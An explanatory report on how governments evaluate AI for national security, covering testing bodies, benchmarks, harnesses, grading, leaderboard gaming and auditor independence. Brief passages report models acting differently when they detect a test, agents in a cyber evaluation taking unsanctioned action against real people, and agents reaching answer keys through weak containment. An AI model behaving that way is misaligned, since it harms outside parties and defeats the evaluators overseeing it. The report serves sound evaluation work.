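# Government evaluation of AI for national security: independence, reproducibility and audit trails

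## What is tested, who tests it, and what are the parts of a test?

In government evaluation of AI for national security, public agencies, or others acting on their behalf, test AI systems to inform decisions about defence, intelligence and public safety. An evaluation is a planned test that produces evidence for a stated decision or claim. The practice is young, and Britain has tested the most capable commercial models only since November 2023, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The equivalent American centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

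Whether to trust a test result depends on how it was produced. Evaluators are independent to the degree that no one with a stake in the score controls or pays them. A result is reproducible if a different team, following the documented method, gets the same result within a stated margin of error. An audit trail is a set of records complete and protected enough for a third party to reconstruct how the score was produced.

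### Two purposes

Governments test some AI models for dangerous capabilities, chiefly the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using a public benchmark called ExploitBench. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and a test item is one question or task. Each of ExploitBench's 41 items is a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. CAISI (2026) reported a score of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable at hacking among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running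 code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the best American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 items.

The two institutes also tested the model on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it and gives it access. The conclusion is suitably narrow, because the network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its designers had deliberately included.

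The other purpose is to find out whether a system is fit for a particular defence or intelligence job. The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH in which software and human staff both draw up "courses of action", plans that match aircraft, weapons and routes to a military problem. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that one problem in the third round was how to protect a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. Human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and the software took less than one. The US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that evaluators judged 97% of the best software's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human plans. This comparison somewhat favours the software, because it sets the best product against human planners in general.

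Two accounts of the previous round give different impressions of the software's plans. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as the humans. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that Major General Robert Claude told a conference the software had produced ten options in about eight seconds, while staff needed some 16 minutes for three, but that its options were not necessarily fully viable. Both can be true if many of the human plans were unworkable too. The official account also says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid plans from 70% to over 90%, so a score of this kind applies to one version of the software and may not hold for the next.

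The more serious mistake in a danger test is a score that is too low, because a model that can do harm then passes as harmless. In a fitness test, it is a score that is too high. A developer benefits from a low danger score, which spares it scrutiny, and from a high fitness score, which wins it contracts. Sometimes both kinds of test measure the same ability. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps to judge whether models are dangerously good at hacking. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency has also been trying out Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in American military networks and in those of foreign adversaries.

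### The testing bodies

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the new name. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with President Trump's attempt to rebrand artificial intelligence as "Super Intelligence". The centre leads the government's unclassified evaluations of commercial models, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and also assesses models from rival countries. Developers take part voluntarily. NIST notes that they often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do.

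The centre also chairs a taskforce, TRAINS, through which other agencies contribute expertise and take part in testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as of November 2024, including the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security. By May 2026 the taskforce had more than ten member agencies.

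The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, is part of the Department of Defense. Some recent documents call the department the Department of War, a secondary name that the Trump administration authorised. Since the White House issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in June 2026, the NSA's director has used classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to warrant special treatment.

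Several offices in the department handle fitness testing. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issues guidance and methods for testing AI and helps to develop common tools. It must also remove obstacles to AI adoption, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, and the two duties may conflict when a test delays adoption. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of whether equipment works in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for AI. It requires a set of test data that developers never see, but the December 2024 edition leaves out generative AI, the class of system that includes chatbots, until suitable procedures mature. Everstine reports in *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth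 ordered deep cuts to the operational test office in May 2025.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies. Its director, Jay Clayton, has also chaired the President's AI task force since October 2026, according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Yildirim, 2026). In March 2026, DIU and ODNI jointly invited companies to build a common testing system under the name MYSTIC DEPOT (*Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing*, DefenseScoop, 2026).

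The UK AI Security Institute tests AI for the British government and often works with CAISI. The UK and the United States both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The Network works on shared methods, and its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers most of the steps between a test question and a published score.

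### From test item to decision

To illustrate those steps, suppose an intelligence agency is considering buying an AI system to sort incoming reports. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, hopes AI will let analysts triage far more of what the agency collects. In this example, a retired analyst writes a test item that contains 40 short reports on shipping near a port and asks which ship secretly transferred cargo at sea and which reports show it. The answer key reads "Halcyon; reports 7, 19 and 31".

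The item itself can be faulty. A second ship may fit the evidence equally well, or the puzzle may be much tidier than real reporting. An overly tidy puzzle lacks construct validity, which means that it does not measure the ability it claims to measure. If the item or its answer is in the model's training data, the item is contaminated, and a correct answer may be mere recall. The item's author and any vendor who sees it early can influence this part of the test.

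Next the evaluator wraps the item in a prompt, the full text that the model receives, with instructions on how to answer. Wording that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's score is then a poor measure of what it could have done. Evaluators therefore adjust prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model can do, a practice called elicitation. They risk tuning the prompt on the same items that produce the final score, which the International Network ranks among the most common and consequential mistakes. Its guide suggests tuning on about 70 to 80% of the items and keeping the rest unseen for the final run.

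The prompt goes to the system under test. A language model by itself only generates text. A scaffold, which is the set of tools, prompts and control loop around the model, lets it act as an agent, taking one step after another. Here the scaffold gives the model a search function for the 40 reports and allows it 30 steps. The same model would do worse with a less effective search function. The company that hosts the model can also affect the result, since it may serve a compressed version or one that handles less text at a time. Safeguards can cause refusals, and some models behave differently when the prompt contains signs of a test. The developer or the host controls much of this, and an evaluator who reaches the model over the internet sees little of it.

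The evaluation harness is the software that feeds items to the system, runs it, collects its outputs and passes them to the grader. Two widely available harnesses are Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore (unrelated to the company behind Kimi). Whoever configures the harness decides what the agent can reach. If the agent can reach the answer key or the internet, it may find the answers without solving the tasks. Poor containment can also let an agent cause harm outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The harness also writes the log, a full record of the run's inputs, outputs, tool calls, settings and grading decisions.

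Suppose the output is "MV Halcyon; reports 7, 19 and 22", and one of the three reports is wrong. A length limit in the test settings might have cut the output short and lowered its score. The grader, meaning whatever decides if an output is right, can be a program, a person or another AI model. A program that looks for an exact match would fail this answer for both the extra "MV" and the wrong report. A human analyst would be more sensible, but slow and expensive over thousands of answers. Many evaluators now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades against a rubric, or written marking scheme. Say the rubric gives two points for the ship and one for each correct report, and the pass mark is four points out of five. The answer earns exactly four, so it would have failed if the pass mark were any higher. The choice of judge might also decide the result, if the judge is lenient or comes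 from the same developer as the system under test. The International Network advises evaluators to check a judge's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample.

Models seldom give the same answer every time, so the evaluator runs the item three times. The model passes twice and fails once. The item scores 1 if any success counts, or two thirds if the evaluator averages the three runs. The right choice depends on the test's purpose. An attacker can usually try again and needs to succeed only once, so a test for dangerous capabilities has reason to count the best attempt. The average is more useful to an analyst who will ask once and act on the answer.

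The aggregate is the score across all the items. If the system passes 164 of 200, it scores 82%. If the items are treated as a random sample of the work, the standard error is the square root of 0.82 × 0.18 / 200, or about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 77% to 87%. An agency with a pass mark of 80% could not be confident that the system meets it. Most of the failures might also have come from reports in one foreign language, which the average would not show.

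Then someone writes the report, choosing which runs to include, which competing systems to compare and which caveats to keep. A contractor hoping for more work or a manager whose project is late has reasons to make the system look good. An official reads the report and decides whether to buy, and can set the pass mark after seeing the score unless someone fixed it beforehand. According to Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), DIU wanted its benchmarks to establish what counts as a good score and to present results that decision makers could easily understand and act on.

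### The cost of a wrong score

National security decisions are often harder to reverse than consumer ones, where a buyer can delete a disappointing app or its maker can fix it. CAISI and its British partner published their findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, and Moonshot AI planned to release the model's parameters by July 27. Once parameters are released, nobody can recall the copies, whatever later tests find. When the question is whether software is fit for use, commanders may have acted on a bad plan before anyone discovers that the software behind it was unsound.

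An enemy looks for a product's weak spots, which ordinary customers find only by accident, and keeps exploiting any it finds. A planning tool that is right 97% of the time is much less reliable if an adversary can steer it towards the other 3%. For this reason, DIU asked for tests that include hostile prompts and failing communications networks.

Errors also take longer to come to light because analysts who work with secret material cannot post complaints or repeat each other's tests in public, as consumers, reviewers and rival firms do. Three agencies that have each met the same failure once may all take it for a fluke. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon's high-risk uses and unusual missions make sound benchmarking even more essential there than in commerce. That argument does not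 apply to the back-office work for which the department also wants AI, because a wrong score there would probably do about as much harm as in any large organisation.

Human review offers some protection. Defense One reported that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry audience in August 2026 that people would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output, though he was speaking of compliance with the law. In the shipping example, a reviewer could open reports 7, 19 and 22 and notice that report 22 proves nothing. But if the system had wrongly set all three aside as irrelevant, the reviewer might never have seen them. DIU's announcement accordingly called for tests of whether people and AI together achieve better results than either alone.

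## What do governments require of a benchmark that commercial practice does not supply?

American defence and intelligence agencies want benchmarks that are built around their own work, applied in the same way to every company's product, and able to run on networks cut off from the internet. Commercial benchmarks rarely meet all three conditions. DIU and ODNI set out these requirements most fully in their call for MYSTIC DEPOT.

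### MYSTIC DEPOT

The agencies wanted an evaluation harness and a set of benchmarks specific to government work. These should allow "rigorous, reproducible, vendor-agnostic" assessment of any AI system against criteria that the government defines, according to the solicitation quoted by DefenseScoop. Peck reports that the system must also give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". The agencies told companies to design for broad use because the government intends to use the harness in many programmes. A shared harness makes results from different offices easier to compare, but a bug in its scoring code would distort decisions in all those offices.

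Companies that offered benchmarks had to explain their method for making them, starting with "requirements elicitation". Here that means finding out from the people who do a job what they need from a system, not eliciting a model's best performance. For the agency in the earlier example, which wants software to sort shipping reports, a company would ask analysts which mistakes cause them the most trouble. Task decomposition then breaks the job into parts that a test can measure, such as matching a ship's name across different spellings or noticing that two reports contradict each other. Input design settles what the system receives, including how many of the 40 reports are irrelevant or badly translated. The scoring criteria have to settle questions such as whether naming the wrong ship should lose more points than naming none.

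The method also had to establish baselines, the reference scores used to interpret new scores. Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, reports that the agencies wanted these to come from open models. A practical advantage of open-weight models is that an agency can keep a copy and run it unchanged for years, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts. If the frozen copy scores 60% one year and 68% the next, something in the test has changed.

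For validation, the agencies wanted benchmarks that are valid, reliable and able to distinguish different levels of performance. Many well-known tests no longer distinguish between models once models become good at them. If two systems score 96% and 98% on 200 items, the difference has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, treating the scores as independent samples, so the gap could easily be chance. Maintenance means replacing items as models improve and missions change, and "gaming resistance" means making it hard to raise a score without improving the ability being tested. Companies also had to supply training materials.

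The benchmarks had to cover unclassified, secret and top secret work, and the harness had to run on unclassified systems, in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Evaluators usually reach a commercial model over the internet, but on an air-gapped network the model, the grader and every tool the agent uses must run inside the network. An agency cannot test a model there if the vendor offers it only as an online service. It also cannot use an LLM judge that runs in a company's data centre, and a substitute judge may grade the same answer differently. The copy of a model installed on a secret network may also be older than the one evaluators tested outside. A score from one network is therefore weak evidence of performance on another until someone has run the same test on both.

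Military networks also fail, or enemies jam them. The agencies asked for tests that simulate "denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited" conditions in a controlled and reproducible way. To compare two agents fairly, the harness might cut off search for both at the twelfth step and restore it at the twentieth. A good agent would notice the loss and report what it could not check instead of making up a report.

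The agencies' most demanding requirement was that subject experts be able to assess workload, usability and mission performance for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Suppose analysts working alone find 70% of suspicious cargo transfers, the software alone finds 85%, and analysts using the software find 80%. The software has helped the analysts, but they have also overruled it when it was right. A test of the software alone would miss such distrust. The Federation of American Scientists gives a real example from ACE, an air-combat programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which expert test pilots often overrode the software too early because its tactics were unfamiliar.

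Tests with people conflict with another of the agencies' aims, assessing new models as soon as companies release them. The harness was meant to take in and evaluate new models automatically, and could probably test one overnight, but recruiting 30 analysts with the right clearances and running them through the same tasks takes far longer. Continuous testing would therefore mostly measure AI alone, and scores for human-AI teams would describe older models.

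Proposals were due by March 24. According to DIU's *Work With Us*, the unit often awards contracts within 60 to 90 days, so a decision would have come by about late June. By early December 2026, neither agency appeared to have announced a winner. MYSTIC DEPOT is good evidence of what the agencies think they lack, but it does not show that anyone can build a system that meets those needs.

### Guidance on method

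CAISI had already begun to write down how to run a sound test. In January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI acknowledged in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies and outside evaluators, but also for buyers. It is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without penalty.

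The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took three design principles from the draft: comparability, external validity and cost control. External validity means that results hold outside the test, which is more likely when test conditions resemble real use. The principles can conflict, as MYSTIC DEPOT's requirement of fairness between vendors shows. A shared prompt may favour one model, even though giving every model the same prompt looks fair. If each vendor supplies its best prompt, the test shows what each model can do, but the score partly reflects the vendor's skill at writing prompts. The Network advises evaluators always to keep the grading constant, and to let prompts and settings vary when they want to find out what a model can do. An agency that plans to give all its staff one standard prompt would have good reason to test with that prompt alone.

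CAISI took comments on the draft until March 31 and did not plan to publish them. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a group of civil rights and civil society organisations, is public. The organisations praised the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it. The draft seems not to have been finalised by July, when the Network was still citing the initial version. NIST covers the statistics of benchmark scores separately, in NIST AI 800-3.

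The Network's own guide appeared that month, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the group's first best-practice document. The Network kept the guide's scope narrow and assumed that evaluators would use existing tests. The guide does not cover how to build new tests, how to interpret results, attacks on a model's safeguards, or studies of how much AI helps people, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. MYSTIC DEPOT calls for nearly all of this work. Because the guide covers only the most settled part of evaluation, an agency that followed it perfectly would still have to solve the harder problems itself.

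In August 2026 NIST published another draft with a broader purpose, NIST AI 200-2, and accepted comments until October 6. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which provide evidence that a system works and serves its purpose. The assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", puts a system through several events, somewhat like an athletics competition, and collects data on each concept of interest. An agency might hold one event on the accuracy of a report-sorting system and another on how analysts use it when they are tired at the end of a shift. This freedom suits unusual missions, but two agencies that design their own events may produce scores that cannot be compared.

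CAISSI has since turned to the effect of AI on people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on November 24, with comments open until February 22. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", and uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Guidance on measuring uplift could serve both of the government's purposes, because the same comparison can show whether a model helps an amateur make a poison or helps an analyst find a ship.

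In the slides for *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) set a modest aim for its guidance: to help working-level testers without AI expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution". That is sensible for an organisation with many programmes and few specialists, though a tester without expertise may not recognise the remaining 10 to 20%. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, call the office's guidelines detailed but note that no active repository of military benchmarks accompanies them. Pentagon testers therefore have few ready-made tests to use.

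The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, similarly governs how projects obtain assurance but does not supply benchmarks. It requires teams to manage the ethical and safety risks of AI and to verify and validate systems, and it makes named senior officers responsible for this. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for a testing network across the alliance but does not specify particular tests either.

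### How companies test and report

A company that releases a model usually publishes a table of benchmark scores with it. The company picks the benchmarks, the rival models, the prompts and the number of attempts. It also runs many of the tests itself and decides how much of the method to disclose. The table can mislead even if every score in it is accurate, as when a company tries twelve benchmarks and publishes only the eight on which it leads.

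Public leaderboards offer a partial remedy because someone other than the developer runs the comparison. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model. Because visitors write the questions and judge the answers, developers don't choose the questions and there is no answer key to leak.

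*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could still influence their Arena results. The Arena let certain companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. It then advertised a high Arena score for a version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released.

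The number of variants matters because the highest of many noisy ratings tends to be too high. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. On average, the highest rating will be about two standard deviations, or 16 points, above the true value. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes, which is about 52.3% for a 16-point lead. Hardly any user would notice that advantage, but it can move a model up several places when the leaders are close together. In practice, variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best is real, provided the company releases the variant it picked.

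Singh and colleagues also found that data from the Arena went mostly to a few companies. They estimated that Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This matters because a developer can train on the questions visitors ask. In an experiment, the researchers added Arena data to a model's training mix until it made up 70% of the total. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

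The Arena's operators disputed the study, saying that any developer could test privately, that this was publicly known, and that the 112% gain came from a different benchmark, ArenaHard. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The objection about ArenaHard is fair, and the figure is better taken to indicate how much familiarity with the questions can help. The point about private variants still holds, because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result no matter who is allowed to do it.

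Companies have good reasons for testing as they do. Developers can begin work on a model months before anyone else has access, and they know which prompts and settings suit it. An outside evaluator may get a poor result through inexperience with the model. Speed also matters, because a developer may replace a model before a slow, careful evaluation is finished. TechNet (2025), an industry group, told NIST that its members already use "industry-approved and science-backed" methods, but a sceptical buyer would want to examine the basis for the industry's approval.

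Shared public tests are the strongest part of the companies' case because they cost little to run, work with many models and give a buyer hundreds of earlier scores for comparison. Anyone can read the questions and find the faulty ones. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. The Network advises evaluators to compare their early results with those published by developers, because a large gap may mean that a host is serving a damaged or cut-down copy of the model. A government that refused to use any commercial test would lose this check and pay for much duplicate work. For office tasks such as summarising public documents, it may need only a commercial score and a short trial.

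### Measuring the right thing

Public tests are much less useful when the job differs from anything they cover. Even an honest, well-run and exactly repeatable test can have this problem, which is one of construct validity. Jensen and Atalan argue that commercial benchmarks have it when the military relies on them. They point to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a text. Both have fixed questions with clear answers, whereas a commander faces incomplete reports and an enemy trying to deceive.

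The two researchers searched arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, for benchmark studies related to language models. The number of studies rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and only about 2% of the total concerned defence. Most of the defence studies covered text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity, so planning, logistics and intelligence analysis received very little attention.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a simple search, which misses classified studies and those that describe military tasks in other words. Two per cent of the 2025 total would still be about 160 studies, and nobody has established what share would be enough. The concentration on cyberattacks and biosecurity is stronger evidence, because those studies mainly help to show whether a model is dangerous, while an officer choosing planning software needs tests of whether it can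 do a particular job.

Derivative security classification, a routine task in American agencies, shows how government requirements differ from commercial practice. Staff who reuse classified information in a new document must carry over the right markings. A test item might give the model a secret report due for declassification in 2041, a confidential one due in 2036 and a newspaper article, along with a two-paragraph summary drawn from all three. The model must mark each paragraph, give the whole summary the higher of the two classifications, carry over the later date and list the sources. A harder version would add a classification guide under which two facts that are unclassified separately become secret together.

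A model could answer a multiple-choice question about the marking rules from memory and still overlook the dangerous combination, although such a question would be easier to grade. Scoring should also account for the direction of errors, because a marking that is too low can expose a secret, while one that is too high can keep a warning from people who need it. Suppose two models each mark 95 of 100 documents correctly, but one model's five errors are all too high and the other's are all too low. An agency might reluctantly accept the first model and reject the second outright.

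*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of construct validity in language model benchmarks, makes eight recommendations that suit this example. They include defining the phenomenon, measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", using a representative set of tasks and analysing errors. If the harness rejects a correct declassification date because the model wrote the month as a word, the score partly measures formatting. If all the sample documents concern ships, the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a report on a human source. Analysing the errors would separate the markings that were too high from those that were too low.

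Another risk, the Network warns, is that evaluators who decide to grade by machine may drift towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score. A program can check a declassification date more easily than it can judge whether a battle plan takes sensible account of political limits, although the latter may matter more to the commander.

### Proposals for defence benchmarks

Jensen and Atalan propose a Defense Benchmarking Suite, to be built jointly by universities, non-profit groups, companies and government. They want evaluators to treat AI systems less like software products and more like junior staff officers, judging how well they interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. They prefer to measure uplift by having people do the same task with and without AI, then recording the time saved, the errors avoided and the reliability of the result. They would run these tests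 in war games and simulations under realistic stress, use protocols shared between agencies and vendors, and keep the benchmarks in an active repository.

The proposal contrasts this with SWE-bench, a popular commercial benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. A fixed bug has a rough market price, because a programmer would have charged for the work. Military decisions have no such price, and often no agreed right answer. Two experienced officers may disagree about which of two plans better serves the commander's intent. Making the test more like real work would improve its construct validity but make grading less consistent, and the proposal does not resolve this trade-off.

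The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to make benchmarking a formal step in procurement before it awards a contract, require vendors to take part, and repeat the tests after deployment because performance can drift. The Pentagon's AI office would keep a central repository of benchmarks and results, and its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would attack the systems as an enemy might. The benchmarks would reflect particular regions and missions, and could measure how often a system correctly identifies objects in satellite images or whether it follows the rules of engagement. The government would take over the lead from vendors. The Pentagon began a benchmarking pilot with Scale AI in February 2024, and the Federation considers such efforts encouraging but too narrow and improvised.

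Testing before an award is the most useful of these ideas because a bad score can still change the decision at little cost. The budget is less convincing. The Federation would add $10 million to an existing $10 million for testing and research, but says benchmarking a single advanced model can cost millions. The money might pay for a few good benchmarks and some staff, but not for continuous testing of every new model in every region and mission.

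In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI under a joint research agreement. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. Experts compiled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale kept the data private so that models could not learn the answers. NIST also uses blind test data in its own voluntary programme, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

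Scale tested about 30 leading models. A typical model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best roughly 67%. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, was most surprised that models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found that they did not.

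DualChem meets several government requirements, including a subject the government chose and questions that models have not seen. Its link to real danger is less certain. Scale wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice, but the published percentages measure how often models answered correctly. A novice might misunderstand a correct answer, lack the equipment to use it, or have found it in a textbook anyway. Measuring uplift directly requires people to attempt a task with and without the model.

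Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions, while his company could build similar tests in any field. Agencies with few specialists may find that division attractive, but a contractor would then make much of the detailed judgement, such as which questions to include and what counts as a correct answer.

The table compares common commercial practice with what MYSTIC DEPOT and the related guidance require or recommend. Actual evaluations may not meet the standards in the government column.

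| | Commercial practice | Government requirements and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the criteria** | The developer selects from public benchmarks, or a leaderboard operator sets the rules | The government defines them for each mission |
| **Who runs the test** | Usually the developer, sometimes a leaderboard operator | An agency or outside evaluator, using the same harness for every vendor |
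| **Who grades** | A program or LLM judge that the developer selects, or public votes | A program, experts or an LLM judge, with the judge's verdicts checked against human ones |
| **What is kept** | Whatever the developer chooses; it often publishes only scores and brief notes on settings | Full logs, settings and versions |
| **Who may see it** | Anyone can see the scores and often the questions; the developer usually keeps the logs | Authorised officials and evaluators; for classified tests, the public may see nothing |

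## How independent must the evaluator be?

An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer can still produce a biased result, for example by grading a model's answers with another copy of that model. Professional rules for auditors mostly concern people and money, and they treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three axes.

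The control axis covers who controls and pays the auditor. The technology axis covers how much the auditor's tools have in common with the system under audit, because systems that share a model tend to miss the same faults. The evidence axis covers who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. Each axis gets a grade, and the lowest is the grade for the whole audit. An audit would get a 0 if the auditor used the developer's own model and relied on the system's account of itself, even if a regulator had appointed the auditor and the auditor had sweeping legal powers.

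### The control scale

Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, but its control axis suits any evaluation. The examples in the table are about the software for sorting shipping reports.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The system or its operators review their own work | The vendor's product team scores its own software |
| **1** | A second team in the same organisation, with the same reporting line | The vendor's testing team, which answers to the same executive |
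| **2** | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A laboratory that the vendor hires |
| **3** | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | A laboratory that the intelligence agency hires, under a contract that obliges the vendor to open its system |

The party with a stake in the score is sometimes inside the government. If an agency's project office has spent two years on the software and wants it used, testers who report to the head of that office are at grade 1, even though no vendor pays them.

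The argument for rating an audit by its lowest grade is that anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one safeguard. Whoever controls the auditor can have any conclusion signed, however good the records are, and an average of the grades would hide this. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the two methods across all 64 combinations of grades, using a mathematical model of how audits catch faults. The average overrated the audit in 92% of combinations, and the lowest grade did so in 27%.

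In the model, if the records would reveal a fault, the chance that an audit finds and reports it is the chance that the auditor notices it multiplied by the chance that the auditor then reports it. The researchers assumed that auditors at control grades 1, 2 and 3 report 60%, 90% and 100% of the faults they notice. An auditor that shares the system's technology notices about 10% of the faults the system missed, and one with entirely different technology notices about 86%. An outside firm that uses the same AI model as the system therefore notices and reports about 9% of these faults (0.9 × 10%), while an in-house team with different technology notices and reports about 52% (0.6 × 86%).

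If these figures are roughly right, an agency would gain more by giving its own testers different tools than by hiring outsiders who use the vendor's tools. But the researchers assumed the figures rather than measuring them, and the comparison depends heavily on the 60%. If a manager determined to save a project let only a tenth of the findings through, the in-house team's figure would also drop to about 9%.

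The two researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of grade 1 on every axis for low-risk systems and grade 2 for high-risk systems. For safety-critical systems, they suggest grade 3 on control and evidence and grade 2 on technology. They call these minimums placeholders, partly because the in-house team in the example fails the high-risk minimum but still outperforms an audit that meets it.

### Testing by agreement

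By May 2026 five American developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed evaluations of some models that were still unreleased.

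The centre has much better access than an ordinary customer, and the government funds it. But it falls short of grade 3 on the control scale because it cannot enforce its access. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that President Trump's executive order asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review but does not make testing mandatory.

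A developer that is free to refuse an evaluation can also cooperate only in part. It might give evaluators the model only three days before launch, withhold the version without safeguards, or rule out tests on a sensitive subject. A finding of "no serious danger" after three days of testing is weak evidence, and a reader who does not know about the deadline will overrate it. The results also cover only the companies that took part, which may well be the more careful ones.

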